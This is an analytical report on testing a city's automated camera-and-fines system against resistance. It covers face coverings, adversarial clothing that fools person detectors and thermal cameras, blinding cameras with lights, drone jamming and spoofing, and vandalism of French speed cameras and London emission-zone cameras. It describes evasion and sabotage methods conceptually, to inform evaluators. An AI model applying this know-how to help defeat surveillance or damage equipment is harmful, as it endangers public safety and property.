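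Infrared-blocking glasses fail against most street cameras because those cameras use visible light. The lenses do interfere with Apple's Face ID, which projects infrared dots onto the face. 404 Media's *Zenni’s Anti-Facial Recognition Glasses are Eyewear for Our Paranoid Age* reports that one pair stopped an iPhone from unlocking, and a tester for the Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review* got the same result with another brand. CaraComp's *Anti Facial Recognition Glasses* (2026) cites a test by the security publication IPVM in which all five video systems still recognised the wearer. Cameras that rely on infrared at night could be more vulnerable.

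The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) writes in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* that there is no reason to trust such clothing without serious testing, and that even a tested product might stop working when the software changes. A vendor's claim that its system can identify people in disguise likewise stops being reliable when people change disguises.

### Which disguise suits which resister

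| Method | Part of the face hidden | Knowledge needed | How it looks to people | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | Mouth, chin, usually the nose | None | Ordinary in many places | Best algorithm failed on 0.60% of masked photographs in 2023 |
| Safety goggles | Eyes and bridge of the nose | None | Plausible on a worker | 40–44% accuracy at a gate |
| Snood over the face | Nearly all, behind thin fabric | None | Obvious | 18–56% accuracy at a gate |
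| Designed make-up | Almost none | A similar model and a photograph of the wearer | Normal | Recognised in 1.22% of frames; 8 of 20 people recognised at least once |
| Patterned glasses | A band around the eyes | A copy of the model, for the original method | Odd | Up to 97% evasion in 2016 |
| CV Dazzle | Patches of the face | How the detector works | Very obvious | Little measurement on current systems |

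The results in the last column come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Still, the crude coverings have a clear advantage for the city's protesters, who face no officers and can spend €20 each. Protesters can use them without knowing anything about the software, and anyone can copy them. 404 Media's *The State of Anti-Surveillance Design* suggests that the most effective gear may already be in people's wardrobes.

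### What a fair test must include

The city's evaluator should give volunteers real coverings and let them choose how to wear these. NIST's *Face Recognition Software Shows Improvement in Recognizing Masked Faces* quotes Ngan advising owners to test their algorithm on their own images, with actual masks. Scarves slip and goggles reflect light, and some people will wear both. The volunteers should include people of different ages and skin colours, because Petrelli and colleagues found that a hat that lit up the face hid white wearers fairly well but black wearers much less well.

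The cameras should stay where the city would install them. Volunteers should look down, turn away and walk in a dense crowd where people block one another, none of which happened at the border or in the corridor. A profile view alone doesn't necessarily defeat good software. ROC (2025), an American vendor, reports that NIST's identification test includes faces turned 90 degrees from the camera. It is less clear how well software can identify someone whose head is turned and whose face is also half covered. Each volunteer should also make some passes with a bare face under the same conditions, for comparison.

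The database has to be as large as the real one. Speed isn't the obstacle, as ROC says its software searched 12 million records in 1.45 seconds. False matches are. Suppose the city stores a million residents and uses the threshold from the 2023 mask results, at which one stranger in a million matches. If a scarf pushes the wearer's own score below the threshold, the chance that at least one stranger scores above it is

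$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

The chance of a false match grows with the number of people on file. If comparisons are independent and the false match rate doesn't change with database size, keeping that chance to about 1% in a search of one million people would take a false match rate of one in 100 million. The stricter threshold would make the system miss more people with covered faces. A trial with 39 people on file would barely show the effect of database size. The evaluator should also include some visitors who aren't in the database, because any name the system gives them is wrong.

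The evaluator should count people as well as frames, and report correct fines, wrong fines and misses separately. The evaluator should also search the stored footage again at the end of the city's 60-day retention period, because a scarf that prevents identification on the day of the gathering may no longer do so on day 59. The recordings may also show how the wearer walks, which could help identify them.

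## Testing detection and tracking against adversarial clothing

A mask can hide someone's identity, but a person detector can still register that someone is there. This software finds people in an image and draws a box around each one. Adversarial clothing is covered with a computed pattern designed to make the detector miss the wearer. In recent experiments, the best outfits hid their wearers in roughly 65% to 95% of frames at a range of a few metres, but they hid someone for a whole three-second walk much less often.

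These outfits also leave the face bare, which makes them less useful to the protester in the worked example. Some software looks for faces without first finding the body, so a patterned shirt would not prevent the fine. Other systems find the body first and then look for a face within that area, and the clothing could defeat those. The evaluator should ask the vendor which method its software uses. Clothing matters more when the authority counts a crowd, watches a closed street, follows someone whose face the camera can't see, or sends a robot to block people.

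### How a pattern hides its wearer

A person detector proposes many boxes in each image, gives each a confidence score between 0 and 1, and reports only those that score above a threshold, often 0.5. It has learned from labelled photographs which shapes and colours tend to go with people, and a pattern on clothing can exploit these associations. *AdvReal* (2025), a study of such patterns, includes heat maps of the parts of a picture that most influence the score. These parts cover the torso and head when a person wears ordinary clothes, but shift to the pattern when the clothes are adversarial.

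To find a pattern, researchers usually start with a copy of a detector and a simulated person. They put a trial pattern on the person, read off the confidence score, use gradients to lower it, and repeat. A pattern tuned to one picture would fail as soon as the wearer moved, so they average over many conditions. Let $p$ be the pattern and $t$ a random combination of pose, camera angle, lighting and printing error. Let $t(p)$ be the resulting picture of the wearer, and $C$ the detector's confidence in the box that fits the wearer best. The researchers look for

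$$\min_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\,C(t(p))\,\big]$$

which is the pattern with the lowest average confidence. The result is only as good as the simulation. Cloth folds, printers can't reproduce every colour, and arms swing in front of the chest.

Success rates also depend on what counts as a miss. Researchers measure the overlap between the detector's box and the true one as the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. Many studies count a detection only if the overlap is at least 0.5, so a confident box around the wearer's legs alone can count as a successful evasion. *AdvReal* reports that a pattern designed against the detector Faster R-CNN and tested on rendered images succeeded 99.6% of the time when the required overlap was 0.5, but only 6.7% of the time when it was 0.1, because the detector still nearly always put a box somewhere on the wearer. If the authority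 only needs to know that somebody is in a closed street, 6.7% is the relevant figure.

### From a T-shirt to a full outfit

In 2020 Xu and colleagues filmed someone in a checkerboard T-shirt to learn how the fabric deforms, then printed an adversarial pattern on a T-shirt. It had a 57% success rate in the physical world against YOLOv2, a detector from 2017, but worked only from the front. In 2022 Hu and colleagues addressed this limit with AdvTexture, which repeats a pattern all over the clothes so that any part facing the camera has some effect.

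People also bend, reach and turn. *UV-Attack* (Li, Liang and Xiao, 2025) therefore used a digital model of the body that can take up poses nobody has filmed. On 1,000 new poses, its pattern had a 92.7% success rate against Fast R-CNN, the detector it was designed on, or 85.8% with an overlap threshold of 0.1. The same method achieved 49.5% against YOLOv8, a 2023 detector that wasn't used in the design. Both results come from rendered images, and the YOLOv8 test left out the varied poses, so 49.5% may overstate the method's success.

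Li and colleagues also had the clothes made, and volunteers wearing them evaded Fast R-CNN in 82% to 85% of frames. A pattern on the upper body alone succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 84% for one that also covered the arms and thighs. A protester would therefore need a full outfit, which is harder to buy for €20 than a scarf and harder to take off afterwards. But Li and colleagues found that a pattern designed for one person also works on others, so thousands of protesters could share the cost of one design, which they couldn't do with the computed make-up.

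A pattern's success rate varies widely between tests. Li and colleagues tested a camouflage-style outfit from 2023 against Fast R-CNN. It succeeded in 97% of images when the simulated wearer held a fixed pose, and in about 26% when the poses varied. *AdvReal* tested the same design on rendered images with other distances and lighting, and it never succeeded against that family of detectors. *AdvReal* also tested YOLOv5 on pictures of people wearing reprints of several older patterns. In good light, AdvTexture's success rate fell from 97% at two metres to 21% at four metres, and the 2020 T-shirt pattern's rate fell from 81% to 8%.

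*AdvReal*'s own pattern performed much better, and the version designed on YOLOv2 succeeded 97% of the time at four metres. These comparisons come from a team testing its own pattern against others, and each percentage seems to be based on about 37 pictures. In poor light, the same version's success rate fell from 94% at three metres to 34% at four. Four metres is also very close for a street camera.

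Newer detectors resist older patterns better, but a newer pattern can still fool them. *AdvReal*'s pattern, designed on the 2017 detector, had a 70% success rate against YOLOv12, released in 2025, while the older patterns reached at most 22%. The abstract describes the 70% as a physical result, but the paper reports it in the results for rendered images. All of these detectors are specialised networks. If a vendor sends doubtful images to a second, more capable AI model, the evaluator should test the two together, because a pattern that hides someone from the first may be obvious to the second.

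### One outfit against nine defences

Researchers have proposed many ways to protect detectors against printed patterns. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* tested nine of them on still frames from videos of two actors turning in circles (about 128 frames per result, judging by the percentages). Without a defence, Faster R-CNN missed the wearer of the final outfit in 96.09% of frames (the abstract says 96.06%). With one, it missed the wearer in 64.84% to 98.44% of frames, depending on the defence.

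Adversarial training, in which a network is trained on manipulated pictures, gave the best protection. When the actors wore clothes designed to defeat the undefended detector, the adversarially trained version missed them in only 5.47% of frames. The team then designed the final outfit against three versions of the detector at once, including the adversarially trained one, and the miss rate rose to 64.84%. A vendor could therefore report the 5% figure accurately by testing only the earlier clothes.

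The outfit is less versatile than the count of nine defences suggests, because two of them produced exactly the same results as no defence for each of the four sets of clothes the actors wore. Those two apparently never reacted, perhaps because their designers built them to find patches rather than whole patterned bodies. From the front, the outfit succeeded more than 80% of the time whichever defence was running, but it worked less well from the side, where the camera sees less of the pattern.

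### Staying hidden for a whole walk

Suppose an outfit hides its wearer in 90% of frames, and a camera films her for 30 frames. If the errors are independent, she stays hidden throughout with a probability of

$$0.9^{30} \approx 4\%$$

If the errors are fully correlated, the pattern either works or fails for the whole walk, and the probability is 90%.

Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, published data that help decide between the two. They designed a shirt, trousers and hat to evade detection throughout a walk, giving extra weight to the frames in which the detector was most confident, since detection in a few frames can be enough to reveal the wearer. They then filmed someone in the finished outfit from 12 directions, indoors and outdoors, in 48 clips of about three seconds and 180 frames each.

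The detector YOLOv3 missed the wearer in 86.2% of frames, and in 19 of the 48 clips (39.6%) it missed the wearer in every frame. This suggests that the errors were strongly but not fully correlated. If they had been independent, the chance of missing every frame in a clip would have been practically zero ($0.862^{180}$), while full correlation would have produced such misses in about 86% of clips.

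We can make this more precise by asking how many independent looks would have given the same result:

$$0.862^{k} = 0.396 \quad\Rightarrow\quad k \approx 6$$

So 180 frames gave the detector about as good a chance as six independent looks, or two per second. Zhou and colleagues also filmed three simplified versions of the outfit, for which the same calculation gives between four and nine looks.

In the example, then, time matters more than the number of frames. These clips run at 60 frames per second, so 30 consecutive frames last half a second and amount to about one look, which leaves the wearer's chance close to 90%. If the camera takes the 30 frames over 15 seconds, they amount to about 30 looks and her chance is close to 4%. Full correlation is the better guess if the camera glimpses her between two parked vans, and independence is the better guess if she walks slowly across a square.

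This is a rough estimate from a small experiment. The team's test for a whole clip was slightly stricter than its test for a frame, so the errors may be more correlated than the estimate implies. Some of the correlation probably comes from lasting conditions, such as the camera's angle to the wearer. In that case, more time wouldn't help the detector unless the wearer turned.

The two measures can also rank outfits differently. When Zhou and colleagues designed the clothes frame by frame, the detector missed the wearer in 71.3% of frames instead of 86.2%. The share of clips in which it missed the wearer throughout fell from 39.6% to 4.2%, or two clips out of 48. Without the hat, the figures were 61.7% of frames and 12.5% of clips, so that outfit evaded the detector in fewer frames than the frame-by-frame design but throughout more clips.

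The city's protesters have no copy of the software, so they would have to design a pattern against one detector and hope that it worked on another. Zhou and colleagues designed their outfit against YOLOv3 and also ran four other detectors on the videos, which missed the wearer in 63% to 84% of frames. The team did not publish whole-clip figures for those four, which would presumably be lower than the 39.6% for YOLOv3.

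### What tracking adds

Surveillance systems rarely treat each frame separately. A tracker links a person's detections in successive frames into a path and can bridge a short gap by predicting where the person will reappear. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, a survey by Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), argues that hiding from a detector in one frame may achieve little if the system recovers the person's identity later. It also argues that single-frame results can't establish robustness, because robustness is a property of the whole system, over time and across sensors.

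The detector found the wearer at least once in 60% of the clips from Zhou and colleagues, and in those clips it found her in an average of about 41 of the 180 frames. The system in the make-up experiment needed only seven frames to raise an alert. A tracker might join the 41 frames into one path or several fragments, depending on how they are spread across the clip, but either would show that somebody had walked past. If the wearer's face was visible in one of those frames, the authority could try to identify her from the stored footage.

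Avoiding detection gets harder with more cameras. A protester with a 40% chance of passing each camera undetected has about a 1% chance of passing five undetected if the cameras' errors are independent. Her chance would be higher if all five ran the same software and filmed her from similar angles.

Tracking can also be attacked. Dela Cruz and colleagues describe attacks that make a tracker swap two people's identities or continue a path that belongs to nobody. In 2024 researchers showed that a printed patch could cause such errors. If a protester's path jumped to the person beside her, the city might fine the wrong person. So the evaluator should check both how often the software detects people and whether each path stays with the right person.

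Dela Cruz and colleagues divide testing into five successive steps. Researchers begin with digital images, then try real garments in a laboratory. Next they vary the distance and the camera, then measure success over time with a tracker. Finally, they add thermal cameras and clothes that the wearer can switch on. Their survey found that most papers cover only the early steps and far fewer cover all five. Even Zhou and colleagues, who used walking clips, tested a detector without a tracker and only in visible light.

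### Cameras that sense heat

A thermal camera records body heat, so it works in the dark and printed patterns have little effect on it. It is of limited use for issuing fines because it is much better at detecting people than at identifying them. It is more useful for guarding a closed street at night.

Clothing can also defeat thermal detectors. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025) made a coat that looks ordinary to the eye but shows a computed pattern to a thermal camera. Eight volunteers turned on the spot three, five or seven metres from the camera. The table shows how often YOLOv9, which the team had retrained on thermal images, missed them.

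| Clothing | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.12% | 8.38% |
| Same elements in random positions | 26.53% | 23.03% |
| Computed pattern | 80.11% | 76.85% |

As in the make-up experiment, the random version shows that the design itself matters. Blocking body heat is not enough, since the team's earlier work found that fully insulated clothing had only a weak effect. The computed pattern also fades in weather above about 30 °C, when the coat and the body are at similar temperatures. The labor needed to make the clothing is another obstacle. Seven people worked over 15 days on an earlier outfit from the same group, though the new one is easier to make.

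An operator can combine visible-light and thermal cameras. If either one is enough to raise an alert, the wearer must defeat both at once. Patterns for one kind don't carry over to the other, because the cameras record different things. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a shirt and trousers that work on both. It reports tests on systems that merge the two images at the start, in the middle or at the end of the analysis, and on pairs of separate detectors. On average, the clothes evaded detection 99.6% of the time in simulation and 71.0% of the time when people wore them.

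The drop of nearly 29 points shows why an evaluator shouldn't accept simulated results from either side. Even at 71.0%, a second sensor protects less than one might expect against somebody who has prepared for it. It should help a lot against everyone else, because a scarf or a printed T-shirt doesn't hide body heat. Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest that the operator can also treat disagreement between the two cameras as a warning sign. A warm body that the ordinary camera can't find in good light would deserve a closer look.

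The T-shirt in *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* also targets both kinds of camera, and its hidden pattern appears within 50 seconds. Several of its designers work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, so at least one state is studying these methods. The abstract reports a success rate above 80% in real surveillance settings, but the paper illustrates those trials mostly with example pictures. When the team pasted its patterns into standard sets of photographs, success ranged from 80% to 89% on one thermal set and from 38% to 54% on one visible-light set. The shirt worked up to about 30 metres from the camera and within 35° of facing it. At greater distances, the pattern was too small and blurred to mislead the visible-light detector.

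That distance limit helps the operator less than it seems to, because detectors also find distant people harder to spot, whatever they wear. The evaluator needs to test volunteers in ordinary clothes at every distance to avoid attributing misses to the pattern when distance alone caused them.

### Clothes that people can buy

A few labels sell anti-surveillance clothing to the public. The Italian brand Cap_able has marketed its patterned knitwear as data-privacy clothing, with designs meant to make a detector classify the wearer as an animal such as a dog or a zebra. Adversarial Fashion is best known for fabrics covered in fake licence plates, which are supposed to fill plate readers with useless records. These fabrics act as decoys and do not hide the wearer.

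The research described above used patterns that the teams designed or reprinted themselves, so it doesn't show how well clothing sold in shops works. Schneier's advice to distrust such clothing until somebody has tested it seriously therefore still seems right. *AdvReal* came closest to an outside test by reprinting older research patterns, most of which failed at four metres. Customers are also at a disadvantage because they rarely know what software a street camera runs, whereas the researchers knew which detector they faced.

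A claim that a jumper "blocks facial recognition" is also doubtful, because the jumper leaves the wearer's face uncovered. Separate software could still find her face even if a detector labels her body a zebra. A useful claim would include the detector and its version, the distance, the viewing angles, and how many people got past the camera without a single detection. It should also include the result for the same people in an ordinary jumper.

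Wearing a pattern that works has risks. *AdvReal* designed its patterns to test the pedestrian detectors of self-driving cars, and someone who is invisible to a police camera may also be invisible to a car, or to a robot that is meant to stop in front of people. Police officers can also easily pick out a distinctive outfit, and an authority could train software to look for the pattern itself. *AdvReal* tested one such program, NAPGuard, which located between 61% and 71% of the patterns. But NAPGuard was one of the two defences that made no difference against the single set of clothes, so a crowd could probably find a pattern that it misses.

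The city's evaluator can buy a few of these garments and give them to some of the volunteers, along with the best published pattern that fits the budget. Other volunteers should wear ordinary clothes with busy prints, to show whether the computed design works any better than those prints. All the volunteers should walk the full width of the square, past every camera, with the tracker running.

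## Testing equipment against blinding, jamming and destruction

Resisters who can't hide from a camera can attack it instead, without knowing anything about its software. The best evidence comes from traffic cameras, which catch offenders and set off a fine with little human help. Drivers in several countries have attacked them in large numbers. In France, vandals damaged most of the fixed cameras in the winter of 2018–2019. Even so, about two thirds of the country's cameras were available in the worst month of 2019, mainly because most of the damage was light. Replacing the destroyed ones took about two years.

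### Blinding a camera with light

A camera's sensor is a grid of pixels, and each pixel can measure light only up to a limit. If a pixel receives light $L_s$ from the scene and $L_b$ from a bright source that someone points at the lens, it records

$$\min(L_s + L_b,\ L_{\max})$$

Once neighbouring pixels reach the limit $L_{\max}$, they all show the same white, and any face there disappears from the picture. Light also scatters inside the lens, so a small source can wash out a much larger area. Many cameras respond by taking in less light, which leaves the rest of the scene too dark. The picture usually returns when the light is gone, though a strong enough beam can permanently damage the sensor.

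To blind a camera, somebody has to keep a light on the lens, and a second camera at another angle may still have a clear view. A crowd can overcome both problems by aiming many lights at once, as protesters in Hong Kong did in 2019. Blinding can also be harder to detect than smashing, because the camera stays connected and may appear to be working on the operator's status screen. The operator therefore needs software that checks whether the picture is usable, as well as whether the camera is on.

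News outlets reported a more dramatic case from Santiago in November 2019. Videos showed Chilean protesters pointing dozens of green laser pointers at a police drone, which then sank towards the ground. The lasers may have blinded the cameras that helped the drone hold its position, or dazzled the pilot's view until the pilot gave up and landed. The battery may also have been low. The videos don't show which of these happened, and a failure rate can't be estimated from one drone. An evaluator could find the cause fairly cheaply by repeating the exercise with the drone in question and checking its flight log.

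### Jamming a drone

A remotely piloted drone depends on a radio link to its pilot and usually on satellite signals that tell it where it is. A receiver can pick out a signal only if the signal is strong enough compared with everything else on the same channel. With a wanted signal of strength $S$, background noise $N$ and a jammer's signal $J$, the ratio that matters is

$$\frac{S}{N + J}$$

Jamming raises $J$ until the ratio falls below what the receiver needs. Satellite positioning is especially vulnerable because its signals travel about 20,000 km and arrive very faint. An attacker can also send counterfeit positioning signals so that the drone miscalculates its location.

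A drone that loses contact with its pilot typically hovers, lands or flies home, depending on its settings. Any of these suits a crowd that wants it to stop interfering. With onboard autonomy, the drone's own computer does the recognising and steering, so it can continue without the pilot. It still needs usable pictures, a way to determine its position, and a charged battery. If it looks up faces on a distant server, it also needs a link to that server. Storing a copy of the database on board would remove the need for that link, but the copy would go out of date and anyone who captured the drone could take it. Sending the evidence to the fines office can wait until the drone lands.

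The war in Ukraine has tested these dependencies harder than any police force could. Both armies jam control links and satellite positioning along the front. By 2025 both were flying large numbers of drones controlled through a thin optical fibre, which radio jamming can't affect. The fibre limits range, adds weight and can snag or snap, so the wide use of these drones suggests that jamming was stopping many radio-controlled ones. Both armies have also used software that keeps a drone on its target during the last part of the flight, where jamming tends to be worst. In many of these designs, a human pilot still finds and chooses the target.

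The mechanisms that defeat drones in Ukraine also apply in a city, but the loss rates don't. Crowds lack an army's jamming equipment, many countries ban the use of jammers, and transmitting reveals a jammer's position. Jamming may also cut off the phones that protesters use to organise. Drones in Ukraine also face gunfire, nets and other drones, so jamming doesn't account for all the losses there. However, it may take less interference to end a police flight than to stop an attack, because a police drone above a crowd has to land when its controls become unreliable, whereas an army can accept losing a cheap attack drone.

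A government might jam protesters' drones or shut down mobile data to stop people from organising. The shutdown would also disconnect any of the government's own cameras and drones that use the same network. A hostile neighbour could also interfere. Airliners around the Baltic have repeatedly lost satellite navigation to interference that governments in the region blame on Russia. An evaluator should therefore test the system with the network down, even if the expected protesters own no jammers.

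### How France's speed cameras fared

France had 2,499 fixed speed cameras and 763 cameras at red lights and level crossings at the end of 2018, according to *La sécurité routière en France* (2020), the yearly report of ONISR, the government's road safety observatory. Attacks on them increased that year when the government cut the speed limit on most two-way country roads from 90 to 80 km/h. They surged in November with the yellow vest protests, whose grievances included the new limit. An interior ministry spokesman told CNN that protesters had damaged 60% of the fixed cameras since 17 November. By March 2019 the interior minister, Christophe Castaner, put the share at about 75%, The Local reported.

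Both figures count every camera attacked, including those since repaired, so they don't show how many were out of action at once. A finance committee report for the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, gives the share of cameras available as 67.82% in March 2019 and 82.27% in December, against a planned 93%. So about 32% were unavailable in the month when the minister spoke of 75% damaged. If the report's figures include mobile cameras, and all of those were working, as many as 44% of the fixed cameras may have been out of action.

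The kinds of damage explain the gap between damage and unavailability. The interior ministry gave totals for January 2017 to January 2021 in reply to Gouttefarde's parliamentary question, *Dégradations des radars automatiques* (2021).

| Damage | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 24,160 | 87% |
| Heavy | 1,948 | 7% |
| Destroyed | 1,663 | 6% |

Light damage includes paint, which a crew can clean off. CNN cites costs of €500 to repair minor damage and €60,000 to €80,000 to replace a camera. At those prices, repairing all the light damage would have cost about €12 million. Destruction was the rarest kind of attack, but replacing the destroyed cameras would have cost €100 million to €133 million.

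Destruction also took the longest to repair. Vandals destroyed nearly a quarter of the fixed cameras between November 2018 and March 2019. Crews finished removing the wrecks at the end of 2019. They finished replacing the cameras outside the motorways a year later, and the ministry expected to finish replacing the motorway cameras by the end of March 2021.

Some of the most effective attacks did no damage. A report for the French Senate explains that a bag over a camera stops it from reading number plates. Partly for this reason, the share of recorded offences by French vehicles that the system could process fell from 75.8% in 2017 to 66.5% in 2018. Courts disagreed about whether bagging a camera was a crime. According to another parliamentary question, Rebeyrotte's *Sanctions pour le camouflage de dispositifs de contrôle et de sécurité*, one court acquitted someone who had taped a bag over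 a camera, and three months later a second court fined someone €1,000, half of it suspended, for doing the same.

### What drivers did when the cameras stopped working

Some covered cameras could still measure speed but couldn't photograph anyone. Castaner said that these devices recorded four times as many violations as usual in December 2018. This is unusually direct evidence about deterrence, because the cameras still counted offences when they could no longer be used to punish drivers. Drivers could see the bag or the paint, and within weeks they were speeding more.

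The figure comes from a minister who was arguing against the vandals, and he didn't say how many cameras it covered. It also describes driving right beside a camera, where people normally brake. Most of the extra offences may have been small, since 95% of the speeding that French cameras recorded in 2019 was less than 20 km/h over the limit.

Nationally, enforcement fell much less than would be expected from the damage figures. Automated speed cameras recorded 12.2 million offences in 2019, 10.9% fewer than in 2018. That total combines two opposing effects, since broken cameras record fewer offences while faster driving gives working cameras more to record. Police officers recorded 9.7% more speeding offences than in 2018, but this added only about 70,000 cases, while the cameras recorded about 1.5 million fewer. Even with plenty of police, France could not replace its cameras with officers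 at short notice.

The French state lost more in uncollected fines than in damaged equipment. The Connexion's *France speed camera damage ‘cost €660m and death rise’* puts the total cost for 2018 and 2019 at €660 million, most of it expected revenue that the government didn't receive. Maintenance in 2019 cost €57.5 million, against a budget of €44.55 million.

### The disputed link to road deaths

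Castaner also said there was a "direct link" between the damage and a rise in road deaths. Deaths rose by nine in January 2019 from a year earlier, and by 37, or 17.1%, in February. ONISR saw signs that drivers had relaxed on all roads, and estimated by April that 60 people would have lived if vandals had left the cameras alone. The link is plausible, since Blais and Carnis (2015) had associated the cameras' arrival with a 19.7% fall in their measure of road deaths.

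Laurent Carnis told The Connexion that the destruction had "without doubt" made the roads more dangerous, but he cautioned that measuring the effect meant accounting for everything else that influences accidents. For example, February 2019 was exceptionally sunny, and sunny weather brings out cyclists. Over the whole of 2019, 3,239 people died on the roads of mainland France, nine fewer than in 2018. According to ONISR's *Observatoire des vitesses* (2020), average speeds that year held steady or fell outside towns but rose in towns.

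A member of the Assemblée nationale went further and argued that the cameras made no difference, because fatal accidents in the Vosges fell by 27% in 2019 even though its cameras were in as bad a state as those elsewhere. This is weak evidence, because only 19 people died there that year and numbers that small often change by a quarter through chance.

Monthly figures allow a better test. *Lowering the speed limit to 80 km/h* (2020), an evaluation by the public agency Cerema, compares deaths in each month with the average for 2013–2017. The table separates the months at the peak of the vandalism from the others.

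| Period | Country roads, mostly with the new limit | All other roads |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 to March 2019 (peak) | 3% below average | 6% above |
| The other seven months from July 2018 to June 2019 | 14% below average | 1% above |

Both groups of roads did worse during the peak, as we would expect if the damage caused deaths. If the five peak months had gone as well as the other seven, about 110 fewer people would have died, with a standard error of roughly 50 from chance alone. But the peak also coincided with winter and with the protests. The timing doesn't fit perfectly either, because deaths on the country roads fell well below average again in April 2019, when the camera network had barely begun to recover.

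Cerema's speed measurements don't show whether the damaged cameras led drivers to speed up. Cars on the roads with the new limit got slightly faster between July 2018 and June 2019, but they had done the same in an earlier trial of the limit, before the wave of vandalism. The charity Prévention Routière (2020) calculated that the new limit should have saved more than 300 lives, and blamed the shortfall partly on damaged cameras and partly on politicians' wavering over the policy. The damage probably led to some deaths, but the figure of 60 is much less certain than it sounds.

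### Harder targets

France replaced many of the destroyed cameras with turrets, which hold the equipment on a four-metre post. The Local's *Dozens of France's new 'invincible' speed cameras have already been vandalised* reported in 2019 that attackers had damaged or burned eight of the 14 turrets in Aude, a southern department, within months. The government also shifted spending away from fixed cameras, and planned to use 82% of its 2020 budget for new devices on cameras it could drive around or relocate. Mobile cameras are harder to find, and drivers can't tell which stretch of road has no camera.

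Replying to Lelouis (2023) in *Sur l'ampleur de dégradation des radars*, the interior ministry said the damage had fallen back to about its 2016 level by 2022. The new equipment may have helped, but the yellow vest protests had also subsided, and the figures can't show how much each contributed. Attacks have since resumed over other grievances. The Connexion's *How much money is generated by fixed speed cameras in France* reports that protesting farmers have destroyed or covered cameras, and that the budget forecasts €693 million from camera fines in 2026, down from €889 million in 2024, partly because of vandalism.

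### London and the United States

London's ultra-low emission zone uses cameras to read number plates and charges the drivers of older, dirtier vehicles £12.50 a day. The zone expanded to the whole city on 29 August 2023, and opponents attacked the new cameras. The police recorded 987 crimes in seven months, 220 for theft and 767 for damage, according to Guernsey Press' *Ulez cameras vandalised and stolen with 987 crimes recorded in seven months*. An earlier count in BBC's *Ulez* gives 510 for April to August, so the rate more than doubled after the expansion, from about 100 a month to about 240. Later totals are higher, and a 2024 freedom of information request to the Metropolitan Police refers to a list of more than 1,700 entries.

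The operator, Transport for London, said that vandalism would not stop the zone from operating and that it replaced damaged cameras as soon as possible. Revenue roughly supports this, since the zone was bringing in about £730,000 a day, equivalent to some 58,000 daily charges. Transport for London also said that 95% of vehicles met the emission standard, but that figure does not show how well the cameras worked, because drivers of compliant vehicles owe nothing whether or not a camera records them. The share of chargeable trips that ended in a payment or a penalty would be more useful.

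London is hard to compare with France because a count of 987 crimes doesn't show what share of cameras were out of action. One report can cover several cameras, and the same camera can appear in several reports. People attacking cameras in London seem to have run little risk of prosecution. By the time of that count, police had charged three people, and prosecutors had dropped one of those cases.

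Americans have more recently damaged, blocked and taken down cameras made by Flock, the company whose licence-plate readers researchers fooled with a patterned car. *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (Anderson, 2026) reports such incidents in dozens of states. One man in Minnesota made a sign to hold in front of the lens, which blocks the view without damaging the camera. Miller (2026), in *Map*, links alarm about the cameras partly to police misuse.

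Flock's size protects it from vandals. *Vigilantism comes for Flock* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the company has at least 135,000 cameras in the United States, and police can search cameras far outside their own area. Vandals would have to disable at least 81,000 to match the 60% that protesters damaged in France. Damaging a thousand would affect less than 1% of the network but could leave several towns with no working cameras. Flock also depends on its customers, so resisters may achieve more by persuading a town council to cancel its contract. An authority that doesn't answer to voters would not have that weakness.

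### How much spare cameras help

A network can lose most of its cameras and still catch most people, provided that people pass several cameras and the losses are random. Suppose 60% of cameras are out and a route passes five of them. The chance that a driver meets none that works is

$$0.6^5 \approx 7.8\%$$

If 44% are out, the highest estimate for France's fixed cameras in March 2019, the chance falls to about 1.6%.

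Real damage isn't random. CNN reported that protesters had put more than 90% of the cameras in one department, Vaucluse, out of service. Suppose the average is still 60%, but half the districts have lost 90% of their cameras and the other half 30%. For a route that stays within one district, the average chance of meeting no working camera becomes

$$\frac{0.9^5 + 0.3^5}{2} \approx 30\%$$

and in the badly hit districts it is 59%. Clustering always raises the average, because the chance of avoiding every camera climbs steeply as the share of broken ones approaches 100%.

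Drivers can also choose their route. If 60% of cameras are lost at random and there are ten separate routes with five cameras each, the chance that at least one route has no working cameras is about 56%. A driver who can see which cameras are burnt, or who reads a shared map, can take that route. The calculation for a single fixed route assumes that nobody does this, so it is a benign test.

A protest is an even worse case for the authority, because everyone knows in advance where it will be. Only the few cameras around the square matter, and only during the gathering. A camera that works 95% of the time is still out for about 18 days a year, and if there are six gatherings that year, resisters could arrange for it to be out during all of them. Spare cameras don't help if they all share one power supply or network connection.

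### What to measure

The evaluator should report availability, repair time and the number of repair staff needed. These depend on one another. If a working camera lasts an average of $T$ days before somebody disables it, and a repair takes $R$ days including the wait for a crew, then in the long run

$$\text{availability} = \frac{T}{T + R}$$

Suppose the city has 200 cameras and resisters disable each working camera after an average of 60 days. If repairs take three days, availability is 95%. If repairs take 30 days, availability is 67%, close to the French figure for March 2019.

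Three-day repairs would mean fixing about 3.2 cameras a day. If each job takes two technicians half a day, the city needs 3.2 technicians at work every day. If attacks became ten times as frequent, a working camera would last six days, and keeping repairs to three days would take about 22 technicians. With the original crew, a backlog would build up until only 19 of the 200 cameras were working. Attackers would then be disabling 3.2 cameras a day, which is as many as the crew can repair. Availability would drop from 95% to about 10% without any change in the equipment.

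The repair crew is part of the enforcer. Its members can refuse to work, and they may need police protection in hostile neighbourhoods. An authority that replaced its police with cameras would still depend on these technicians, though it would need far fewer of them than it had police, and robots may eventually do the job. The vendor should say how many people the system needs both in a quiet month and at the height of a campaign of attacks.

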